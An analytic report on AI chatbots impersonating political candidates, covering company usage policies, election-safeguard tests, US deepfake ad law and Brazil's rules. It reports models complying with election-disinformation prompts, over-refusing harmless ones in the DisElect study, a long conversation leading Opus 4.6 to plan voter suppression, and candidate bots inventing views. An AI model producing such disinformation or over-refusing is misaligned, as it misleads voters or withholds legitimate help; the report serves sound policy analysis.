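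A social network can see who posted a statement and how far it has spread, and can label it, limit its reach or remove it. It can't see the prompt or, in most cases, which model wrote the words. Images are easier to trace. OpenAI adds C2PA information to the images its tools generate, along with an invisible watermark called SynthID that can survive a screenshot. Bernard notes that Google apparently also applies SynthID to text, but a network can't rely on finding a watermark in text from other companies' models. YouTube offers politicians a tool for detecting their likeness, but it doesn't help with written statements.

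Many conversations with campaign bots never appear on a social network. If a bot invents a promise in such a conversation, only the voter, the bot's host and perhaps the model maker have a record of it.

### Three requests under these rules

If a teacher asks a chatbot to write a speech on rents "as Labour would" for a class debate, all three of the companies with detailed rules would almost certainly allow it. One speech for a classroom isn't mass campaign messaging, and the pupils know that Labour didn't write it. However, Anthropic also bans generating false or misleading information about parties and their policies, and its rule doesn't mention intent. Read literally, even an accidental error about Labour's rent policy would break this rule, though Anthropic is unlikely to suspend a teacher over it. The pupils could still come to believe that Labour holds a position it doesn't, and usage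 policies do little to prevent that.

OpenAI prohibits candidates from using its models for a bot that answers voters' questions, whether the bot speaks as the candidate or only about them. Anthropic would probably allow such a bot if it disclosed that it was an AI, since it really would be speaking on the candidate's behalf. Anthropic also bans "fabricated statements", but doesn't specify whether that includes a policy that an authorized bot makes up by mistake. It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule covers "AI Mark", which ran on an OpenAI model and which Sewards, a sitting MP, offered to constituents outside an election campaign. OpenAI counts implied advocacy as campaigning, and a helpful bot with an MP's name and voice arguably advertises the MP.

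In the third request, the user asks for a statement in a rival candidate's name and plans to post it without a label. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid this, but they may have no way of recognizing it. The user can type "Write 100 words on rents as the Labour candidate", which is nearly what the teacher typed. The intent becomes clear only when the statement appears online, and a company that refused every such request would also refuse the teacher's.

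If the statement appears as ordinary text rather than an advertisement, Google's labelling rule doesn't apply and there is no image to carry a watermark. The network would have to rely on its rules against impersonation, and probably on a complaint from the candidate. A moderator can fairly easily judge an account that poses as the candidate, but a quotation posted by an ordinary user is harder to judge because the moderator has to find out whether the candidate said it.

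### DisElect and older models

OpenAI enforced its ban inconsistently at first. Mozilla Foundation researchers generated personalized campaign ads with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription in about five minutes. Anno's avatar and DonBot also ran on OpenAI's technology during election campaigns in 2024.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London ran a more systematic test called DisElect (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*). They gave 13 models 2,200 prompts that could serve a disinformation campaign and 50 ordinary questions about elections. Half of the 2,200 prompts concerned false voting information, such as a changed election date. The other half mostly concerned claims about 50 real members of Parliament, such as that one had misused campaign funds. For each claim,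 the researchers asked for the opening of a news article, a complaining tweet and a reply agreeing with it. They also asked for biographies for the fake accounts that would post this material. They did not try to trick the models.

Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any category. Williams and colleagues conclude that models that refuse malicious requests also refuse harmless ones. Their more detailed results support this for Llama 2 and Gemma, but Gemini 1.0 Pro answered the harmless questions. So even in early 2024, a model could refuse malicious requests without becoming less useful to voters. These comparisons are rough because there were only 50 harmless questions.

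All three models also refused more often when the MP was a woman or belonged to Labour, and they were much less willing to write from a right-wing perspective than from a left-wing one. These uneven refusals could make it easier to spread a false story about a Conservative man than about a Labour woman. Companies have good reason to check for this, because parties that get less protection will see it as political bias.

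A model that complies with a DisElect prompt has not necessarily failed. Williams and colleagues do not argue that models should refuse all of the prompts. A quarter of the claims about MPs were only that they had approved a nuclear power station, and a request for the biography of a left-wing resident of some town is harmless in itself. None of the prompts asked a model to speak as an MP, so the test is only indirect evidence about impersonation. The models tested are also old, dating from 2019 to April 2024, and do not include Claude.

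### Company reports from 2026

Newer tests suggest that models have become much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but about one (99.8 percent). In simulated conversations that imitated influence operations step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent. The single requests may have been easy to classify, and Anthropic wrote both the test and the policy it was testing. The statement in a rival's name would be a harder case, because the request might contain nothing that looks harmful.

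Outsiders have also had more success when they persisted. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* that a long conversation led an older model, Opus 4.6, to produce a plan for discouraging Americans from voting.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations from one week broke the company's election rules, or roughly five conversations. The figure comes from Claude.ai, the consumer app, but campaigns and vendors usually build their bots through developer accounts. One such account can hold thousands of conversations with voters, so a small share of violations could still do a good deal of harm. Election-related use rose sharply by Election Day, when more than 5 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, but Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026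 midterms* (2026) describes misuse as still rare.

AI companies catch some organized operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its policy update mentions state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. These reports show that the companies investigate, but not how many operations they miss.

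As Rijo points out, Anthropic's 2025 policy let it suspend users when it learned of a violation, whereas the new one requires only a suspicion. Acting on suspicion could stop a fake statement before it spreads, but it also makes wrongful suspensions more likely. OpenAI lets users appeal, but this is a weak protection for a campaign that loses access just before an election and regains it just after.

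### What a licence can do once a model is downloaded

None of these companies can suspend a copy of an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer. Anyone who downloads Llama remains bound by Meta's ban on disinformation, but Meta doesn't see the prompts and has no account to close. To enforce the ban, it would have to learn of the breach some other way, identify the user and go to court, probably long after the election. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company that sells candidate bots under its own name, but it will hardly deter an anonymous group or a foreign government.

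A downloaded model retains its training to refuse requests, but the user can weaken that training with further fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning was often unnecessary in DisElect, where Llama 3, an open-weight model, refused few prompts. Participants in a related experiment mistook Llama 3's output for human writing 62 percent of the time, more often than any other model's.

Such a model is also very cheap to run. Williams and colleagues estimated that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial content service, but 30 cents a month through Google's Gemini and $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. Smaller models can run on an ordinary personal computer for almost nothing. A strict policy at OpenAI may therefore do little to stop a determined impersonator but still stop a local candidate who wants an honest, labelled bot and has nobody to set up an open-weight model.

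### The case for acting on distribution

Some researchers conclude that rules should focus on how people spread generated text rather than on how they produce it. Williams and colleagues doubt that safeguards in the model can fully prevent disinformation, because so many of the requests look innocent individually. A false statement in a candidate's name does most of its damage after someone publishes it. By then, the account, the audience and the missing label can be judged without knowing which model wrote the statement. Rules on spreading text would also cover forgeries written by people.

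OpenAI takes a similar view of images and video, pointing out that most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging services. It supports two American bills on AI and elections, and has offered to help networks use its provenance marks. Bernard observes that neither bill appears to put any burden on AI companies, so the position is convenient for OpenAI. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason not to let AI companies leave all the work to the networks.

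The argument for regulating distribution is strongest for an unlabelled statement in a rival's name and weakest for a chatbot that answers voters in private. No social network distributes the chatbot's answers, so a rule about distribution would miss an invented promise unless the voter posted a screenshot. The chatbot's host has the transcripts and could catch it. But OpenAI and Anthropic write their rules mainly for whoever uses the model, and neither requires a host to get the candidate's written consent or check the bot's answers against the candidate's platform. Either company could make both a condition of access for vendors of political bots. This would take little effort and would cover conversations that social networks can't see.

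## Deepfake advertisements and the law in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend a customer's account, but they can't fine an impersonator or stop one who uses someone else's model. Legislatures can do both. American lawmakers who have written rules on AI in elections mostly had faked video and audio in mind, and the 2026 midterms produced far more such fakes than any earlier election.

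### AI advertising in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI through October 11, 2026. Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts the spending on them at $137 million. The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The 2026 ads ran in 34 states. Republicans paid for 81 percent of them and Democrats for 12 percent.

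Spending rose steeply towards the end of the campaign. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reported 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, put the total at $187 million, with 90 percent of the ads coming from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

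These totals are probably too low, because the researchers find AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and synthetic visuals, and miss subtle uses. The totals also cover much more than deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the AI in an ad can be anything from a handshake that replaces stock footage to a candidate's likeness. Even $187 million is less than 2 percent of all campaign advertising, which the tracking firm AdImpact estimated at more than $10 billion.

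As the number of ads grew, a smaller share of them carried labels. In May, 48 percent of the ads the Wesleyan Media Project had found disclosed their use of AI, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). By October the share was 27 percent. The real share is probably lower, because the researchers search for disclaimers and so are more likely to find labelled ads.

### The Paxton advertisement

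Around the start of September 2026, the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, released an ad in which a realistic AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, sits at a desk and appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) quotes the opening line, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." In this version of Genesis, God then creates six genders. By the end of the ad, the figure is drawing its own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible.

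Journalists disagreed about whether the words were Talarico's. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Dale Leal writes that it quotes remarks he had made. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) gives the most precise account, reporting that the ad combined real remarks from different occasions, altered some of the wording and sometimes dropped the context. In a 2021 debate on transgender athletes in the Texas legislature, Talarico had said that God is nonbinary and that science recognizes six biological sexes. The ad changed the claim about six sexes into a commandment about gender. It therefore only partly misstated his position, but it was plainly an impersonation because he had never delivered the speech.

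After 20 seconds a notice appeared at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." A viewer could reasonably take this to mean that the pictures were fake and the words were real, which is only partly true because the campaign had edited his remarks. A label that disclosed the editing would have been more useful.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own. That seems right, because if Paxton had shown the original recording, Talarico would have had to defend what he said in 2021. Because the ad was synthetic, Talarico could answer that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes Talarico's reply ad, in which he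 walks past television sets playing the attacks and says he doesn't need AI "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI."

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad by Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, that makes the disclosure part of the impersonation. In it, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro announces that AI made the ad "thanks to big, beautiful data centers". In Michigan, a super PAC ad showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a card reading "Death to America". The ad had written and spoken AI notices, but neither helped voters judge the group's defense that the scene was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements".

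### Whether the advertisements changed votes

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) calls Talarico, who won, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. It also reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

The election result is weak evidence that the ads failed. Republicans lost heavily across the ballot, so almost anything they spent money on looks ineffective, and Talarico might have won by more if Paxton's ad had never run. Measuring the ad's effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Walker that people can keep a bad feeling about a politician even after recognizing a scene as synthetic.

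Still, neither the election nor the one before it supports the fear that deepfakes can easily swing a race. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that 2024 "was not 'the AI election'", because people who wanted to mislead voters managed well enough with ordinary false posts and out-of-context clips.

The ads may have damaged the campaigns' own standing. A survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood cites, found that 95 percent of likely voters considered it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 percent objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. Most voters apparently don't think a candidate's consent makes a synthetic voice acceptable.

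### Doubt about genuine recordings

Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries more about politicians dismissing real recordings as deepfakes than about people believing AI fakes. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage that liars gain this way the "liar's dividend." Donald Trump tried this tactic in August 2024, when he claimed that AI had generated the crowd shown at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so the claim was easy to refute.

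A private conversation with a chatbot has no such witnesses. If a voter publishes a screenshot of a promise from a candidate's bot, the campaign can call it a forgery, and the voter may be unable to prove it is real unless the campaign releases its records. Survey experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno suggest that such denials work better for text than for video. Politicians who falsely called a real scandal misinformation regained some support among people who had read about the scandal, but largely not among those who had seen it on video.

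Voters may also stop trying to tell the difference. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that people are tempted to conclude, "I'm not going to believe anything." A researcher quoted by NPR (2024) thought this had already happened in the 2024 elections, when "people just started to give up". In a Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. These predictions and impressions don't measure how many voters rejected something true, but the worry is still a good reason for lawmakers to care about unlabelled fakes that fool nobody.

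### The federal rule against posing as a rival

The closest federal rule is half a century old. In 1972, operatives working for Richard Nixon's re-election sent a letter on the stationery of Edmund Muskie, a Democratic rival, that accused two other Democrats of sexual misconduct. Congress responded with a law on "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority". It bars candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, from fraudulently presenting themselves as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting" for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party.

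The word "writing" means that the law covers forged statements as well as forged recordings. But its first clause binds very few people. It doesn't cover super PACs that act independently of a candidate, anonymous accounts, foreign governments, or anyone running for governor or mayor. Citizens for Sanity is also an outside group. Its ads had a synthetic Talarico say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact. A second clause applies to everyone, but only when the impostor is asking for money.

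In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the law, to write a rule on deepfakes. The Commission declined in September 2024. Huangpu reports that it concluded its existing rules already prohibited campaigns from using AI for this kind of misrepresentation. The Commission would apply the law to any technology, case by case.

That answer is reasonable, since using a machine makes a forgery no better or worse, but it leaves a difficult question open. The law applied to Paxton and his campaign because he was a federal candidate, but did his ad present the campaign as speaking *for* Talarico, or only speak about him in a misleading way? Public Citizen had argued that faking an opponent's speech counts as speaking for the opponent. The campaign could reply that federal ads must identify who paid for them, so no viewer who noticed the sponsor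 would think Talarico had made this one. The Commission also needs four votes to open an investigation, and its members, no more than three of whom may come from one party, have often deadlocked.

Television stations couldn't block Paxton's ads either, because federal law forbids broadcasters to censor ads bought by legally qualified candidates. They could have refused ads from an outside group.

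### The New Hampshire robocall

Telephone law has been tougher on AI, for reasons that have little to do with elections. On January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice like Joe Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer had recently worked for Dean Phillips, whose supporters were running Dean.Bot at the same time. He said he acted alone, and the Phillips campaign denied any knowledge of the call.

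The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services and broadcasting, acted within weeks. A 1991 law already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is artificial. A campaign therefore generally needs a person's consent before an AI voice calls their mobile phone, even if the call discloses that the voice is AI-generated. Two months before the ruling, Shamaine Daniels's AI caller, Ashley, had phoned thousands of voters. A campaign copying this now would first have to collect consent, which removes much of the appeal for a little-known candidate. The ruling is less secure since the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial judges don't have to accept the Commission's interpretation of this law.

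Kramer's largest penalty was a $6 million fine from the Commission for falsifying the caller ID, an offense that did not depend on the AI voice. The calls had displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. He argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. The recording also never gave Biden's name. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Even in such a clear case of impersonation, with a cloned voice, a confessed organizer and instructions not to vote, the prosecution failed on the details of who counts as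 a candidate.

If Kramer had sent the same message as a text signed "Joe", the ruling on artificial voices would not have applied. The rules on caller ID do cover text messages, so he could still have faced a fine for the false number. A campaign that texts from its own number and lets a bot write the replies breaks neither rule.

### Labels and bans in the states

States have filled some of the gap. Solender counts four that prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 that require some form of disclosure. Greenwood counts 30 that require a disclaimer, probably because the two sources classify the laws differently. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) blames this patchwork of laws for the many unlabelled ads. Georgia has no disclosure requirement, and a Republican super PAC there ran unlabelled deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff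 getting beauty treatments. Pennsylvania had no AI election law to apply to Garrity's deepfake of Shapiro.

State disclosure laws differ in which uses of AI need a label and what the label must say. Michigan requires a label only on deceptive uses, and the label describes the media as manipulated. Florida's label names artificial intelligence and is required on a wider range of uses. Marketplace (2024) interviewed a researcher who had tested both wordings. People who saw Michigan's tended to assume ordinary video editing. The research also suggested that labels can hurt the candidate who runs the ad, which gives campaigns a reason to argue that their ad doesn't need one. In New York, for example, Democrats asked officials to investigate a Republican campaign's ad about Governor Kathy Hochul over missing labels, and the campaign called the ad satire.

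Texas was among the first states to choose a ban. Its 2019 law makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the intent is to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen, and its maker must have intended to deceive. Paxton's earlier ad of his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat would be unlikely to qualify, since Deseret News describes it as obviously fabricated. The Genesis ad came out about two months before the election, so its release fell outside the 30-day window. If the campaign had kept running it in October, the label would have helped rebut a charge of intent to deceive. A 2025 bill to require disclosure in political ads (The Texas Tribune, 2026) passed the Texas House but never became law.

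Minnesota's 2023 ban is broader. It covers images and sound as well as video. It applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake without the depicted person's consent, in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election, if they know it is a deepfake or recklessly ignore the possibility. Legislators have since extended the period the ban covers. A first offense can bring 90 days in jail, and a candidate who breaks the law can lose the nomination or the office. Labeling a deepfake is not in itself a defense, but the law covers only material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, so it excludes most parody.

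California tried to regulate both the people who make deepfakes and the platforms that carry them. In September 2024 it enacted AB 2839, which let candidates and others sue over materially deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content around elections. A third law requires political committees to disclose AI-generated images, audio and video in their ads.

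### How the bans fared in court

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", sued over AB 2839 and AB 2655. In July 2024 he had released a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which a cloned voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom responded that such a video should be illegal. The satirical site Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's network X also brought challenges.

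In October 2024, Judge John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law restricted speech because of its content, so California had to prove it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. Mendez thought rebuttals, fact-checks and existing defamation laws could protect elections with less damage to free speech. The parody label was a particular problem because it had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls showed that it would fill his whole screen. Mendez struck down the law in August 2025.

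The same month, Mendez struck down AB 2655 on a different ground. Section 230, a federal law, prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. AB 2655 made platforms responsible for other people's deepfakes, so Section 230 overrode it, and Mendez did not need to decide whether it also violated free speech. These decisions came from a trial judge, so they do not bind courts elsewhere.

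Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, where he sued with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his videos. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the state's deepfake law while the case went on. She reasoned that Kohls had little to fear from prosecutors because he labelled his videos as parody, so no reasonable person would take them for real. Franson had waited 16 months to sue, which suggested that the matter was not urgent. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Provinzino also excluded a statement that the state had submitted from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, because it cited articles that do not exist. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help write it.

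X separately sued over Minnesota's law in April 2025. It could use the Section 230 argument that had succeeded in California, and it also argued that the threat of criminal charges would lead platforms to remove anything that looked doubtful. Huangpu's 2026 article still lists Minnesota and Texas among the states that ban political deepfakes before an election.

### Federal moves against state AI laws

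The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to threaten to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

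An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one did not mainly target disclosure rules for political ads. The state laws still existed in October 2026, when Solender also noted that no federal law specifically regulated AI-generated political ads. According to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won Congress. They have since won Congress, but a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

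### The free-speech case against regulation

The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had lied about winning a medal, and most of the justices agreed that speech doesn't lose protection merely because it is a lie. Two years later, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot measures. Opponents of deepfake laws argue that if a state can't punish a campaign for lying in words, it shouldn't be able to punish the same lie in pictures.

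Besides citing precedent, opponents of the bans argue that whoever decides which political speech is deceptive will usually hold office or work for someone who does. Newsom demanded a ban on a video that mocked a leading member of his own party. Paxton was the chief legal officer of Texas while his campaign was running a deepfake. Bans also apply just before an election, when political speech matters most and a court has no time to correct a mistake. A satirist who faces jail or even a lawsuit will drop the joke without voters ever knowing about it. The targets of deepfakes are also among the people best able to reply. Talarico answered Paxton's ad with one of his own and won.

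This argument is persuasive against a ban that makes no allowance for labels or parody, but weaker against a rule on impersonation. A deepfake makes a false claim about a candidate and also forges evidence that the claim is true. Courts have long allowed governments to punish fraud and the impersonation of public officials, and the opinions in *Alvarez* accepted both. A candidate can also reply publicly to a fake only if they know about it. Talarico could see Paxton's ad, but a candidate cannot answer what a bot writes to one voter in private.

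### Text bots under these laws

Most of these laws don't apply to a persona model that only produces text. Texas's law covers video, Minnesota's covers recordings, images and representations derived from them, and California's AB 2839 covered "audio or visual media". The exception is a California law, in force since 2019, that covers text. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while misleading them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content in order to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

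| Rule | Unlabelled fake party statement | Labelled parody bot | Honest bot that errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law on misrepresenting campaign authority | Only if a federal candidate or agent is behind it, or it asks for money | No, because there is no fraud | No, because there is no fraud |
| Federal rule on artificial voices | No | No | No |
| Texas and Minnesota deepfake laws | Almost certainly not | No | No |
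| California bot law | Only if an undisclosed bot delivers it | No, if it discloses that it is a bot | No |
| Defamation | Possibly | Rarely | Rarely |

In the most harmful of the three cases, an anonymous activist has a model write a statement in which the Democratic Party promises to cut pensions, and posts it as genuine. The federal law would apply only if the activist worked for a rival federal candidate. California's bot law doesn't apply, because a person posted the statement. The deepfake laws have an additional gap here, because they protect real people, not parties. Texas once had a broader rule against misrepresenting the source of a campaign communication, which did cover text, but the state's highest criminal court struck it down in 2024 for violating free speech. The party could sue for defamation, but it would have to identify the activist and prove that a false promise had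 damaged its reputation, and a verdict would come long after the election.

The Federal Election Commission has long recommended that Congress extend the law against fraudulently misrepresenting campaign authority to everyone. This change would close most of the gap without mentioning AI. It would also be easier to defend in court than a deepfake ban, because it would punish fraudulent claims to speak for someone else without restricting criticism or parody.

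ConnieChan.ai, the bot that Scott Wiener's campaign built to mock his opponent, is legally much safer. The federal law applied to Wiener because he was running for Congress, but the site identified itself as parody and introduced "Connie" as an AI. Those disclosures make fraud very hard to prove and satisfy the bot law. The bot's joke about Chan's citizenship would be the best basis for a defamation claim, but the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that public figures can't recover damages for a parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact. Someone who posted a screenshot without the label and passed it off as Chan's own words might be liable even if Wiener was not, and an image of text could conceivably count as visual media under some state laws.

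Nearly all of these rules require fraud, knowledge or an intention to deceive, so they don't cover a bot that makes a mistake without being meant to deceive anyone. Bentley Hensel was a federal candidate when his DonBot gave a wrong answer about Don Beyer's presidential endorsement, but he openly presented the bot as an imitation and apparently didn't plan the error. When a campaign's own bot misstates its candidate's policy, there is also no impersonated opponent to complain.

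Defamation law offers little help with such mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. A candidate, like any public figure, would also have to prove that the bot's maker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Knowledge would be easier to prove after the candidate reported the mistake, because a campaign that kept running the bot without correcting it could no longer claim that it hadn't known. Section 230 may not protect the maker, since the bot writes its own answers instead of carrying someone else's, but courts have not settled this.

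## Brazil's ban on simulated conversations with candidates

A Brazilian rule from February 2024 lets campaigns use labeled chatbots and avatars to talk to voters, but bans them from simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. The ban applies even if the campaign did not mean to deceive anyone and the bot said nothing wrong. American law, by contrast, mostly does not restrict text bots unless someone can prove fraud.

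The rule comes from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), whose seven ministers oversee Brazil's elections, judge disputes about them, and write the detailed regulations. They must finish the regulations by March 5 of an election year. This arrangement lets Brazil respond to new technology much faster than the US Congress does, but it also lets a narrow majority of ministers reinterpret a rule in the middle of a campaign, as happened in September 2026.

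### Labelled assistants and simulated candidates

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) amended the court's main resolution on electoral propaganda, which in Brazil means campaign material. Anyone who uses AI-generated images or sound in such material must disclose explicitly, prominently and accessibly that it is fabricated or manipulated and which technology they used. An audio message needs the notice at the start, a still image needs a watermark, and a leaflet needs the notice on every page. Sharpening a picture or designing a logo requires no notice.

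The same duty applies to chatbots and avatars that a campaign uses to communicate with people. The ban, at the end of the same sentence, covers "any simulation" of a dialogue with the candidate or another real person.

Ashley, the AI caller that phoned Pennsylvania voters under its own name, would probably be legal in Brazil if its makers disclosed the technology behind it, but they declined to do so in any detail. The "virtual assistant" that texted Wisconsin voters about Chris Taylor would also be legal. Takahiro Anno's avatar, ConnieChan.ai and DonBot would be illegal, because the ban has no exception for parody or for bots that identify themselves as bots.

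The ban covers simulated conversations with real people, but not with parties. A bot that speaks as the Workers' Party and promises "we will cut fuel taxes" doesn't simulate a conversation with any real person, so a campaign could presumably run one with a label. This looks like a gap, because Brazil elects its lower house by proportional representation, and a voter who misunderstands a party can easily help elect candidates they don't want. The ban also applies only to campaign communication, so it doesn't stop a voter from asking ChatGPT to answer as President Lula, or a university from putting a persona model online for research.

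### Whether a candidate can agree to it

The conversation ban doesn't mention consent, whereas the resolution's next article bans deepfakes "even with authorization". A candidate who wanted a chatbot in their own voice could argue that the court would have ruled out consent here too if it had meant to.

It is more convincing to read the ban as applying even when the candidate has approved the simulation. The sentence regulates how campaigns talk to voters, and the first person it bars them from simulating is "the candidate". A campaign almost always has its own candidate's approval. If approval were enough, this part of the ban would cover little besides bots of rival candidates, and the court could have written that more simply. The word "any" also supports this reading.

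The case of "AI Mark" in Leeds also supports a ban that applies even when the candidate consents, because the MP cooperated fully and the bot still invented views for him. The ban restricts campaigns fairly little, since they can load the same documents into a bot that talks about the candidate in the third person. But that bot can misstate the candidate's pension policy just as easily, so the Brazilian rule addresses impersonation but does little to prevent misattributed positions.

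The court kept the ban for the October 2026 general election. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) rewrote the paragraph on penalties but kept its reference to the conversation ban, and added a reference to a new rule about the days around the vote.

A company that carries content or a service that breaks the rules must immediately remove it or shut it down, on its own initiative or on a judge's order. The court can then investigate the campaign for abuse of power, and the candidate can lose their registration or, after the election, their seat. Brazilian law requires grave circumstances for a finding of abuse, so a senator is unlikely to lose their seat over one badly labelled chatbot. Still, the risk of losing a place on the ballot gives a campaign a much stronger reason to be careful than the risk of losing an OpenAI account.

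### The last 72 hours

The ministers approved Resolution 23.755 unanimously on March 2, 2026, after a public hearing and 326 suggestions. Its best-known rule applies from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that time, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI-generated content that uses the image, voice or *manifestação* (a statement or expression) of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is correctly labeled. If both periods count from the close of voting, as the wording suggests, the ban for the first round ran from Thursday afternoon, October 1, to Monday afternoon, October 5.

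Kassio Nunes Marques, the minister who drafted the text, said the court wanted to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election. A fake released the night before a vote leaves no time for a reply. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a legal analysis for the free-speech group ARTIGO 19 and two research organizations, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) suppose that the court had a case from Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn and asking people to vote for a rival.

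Boselli and colleagues point out that Brazil already prohibited such a video at any time because it was a deepfake. They suspect that the court wanted to stop even lawful, labelled AI content for a few days but did not fully express this in the rule.

However, the word *manifestação* may make the new 72-hour rule broader than the 2024 deepfake ban, which covers only audio and video. A written endorsement that a model composes in a senator's name is a *manifestação*, even without any image or voice. On this reading, the rule covers generated text, which few election rules on AI do anywhere. A defendant would argue that the rule is part of an article about multimedia content and should have the same limits.

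Chatbots pose another difficulty because they write something new every time a voter sends a message. A labelled assistant that paraphrases the candidate's speeches arguably uses the candidate's *manifestação* in every reply. Taken literally, the rule might require the campaign to switch the assistant off just when undecided voters are most likely to consult it. The campaign could argue that a private reply isn't a publication. A clear exemption for third-person assistants would have settled the question.

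### Chatbots that recommend candidates

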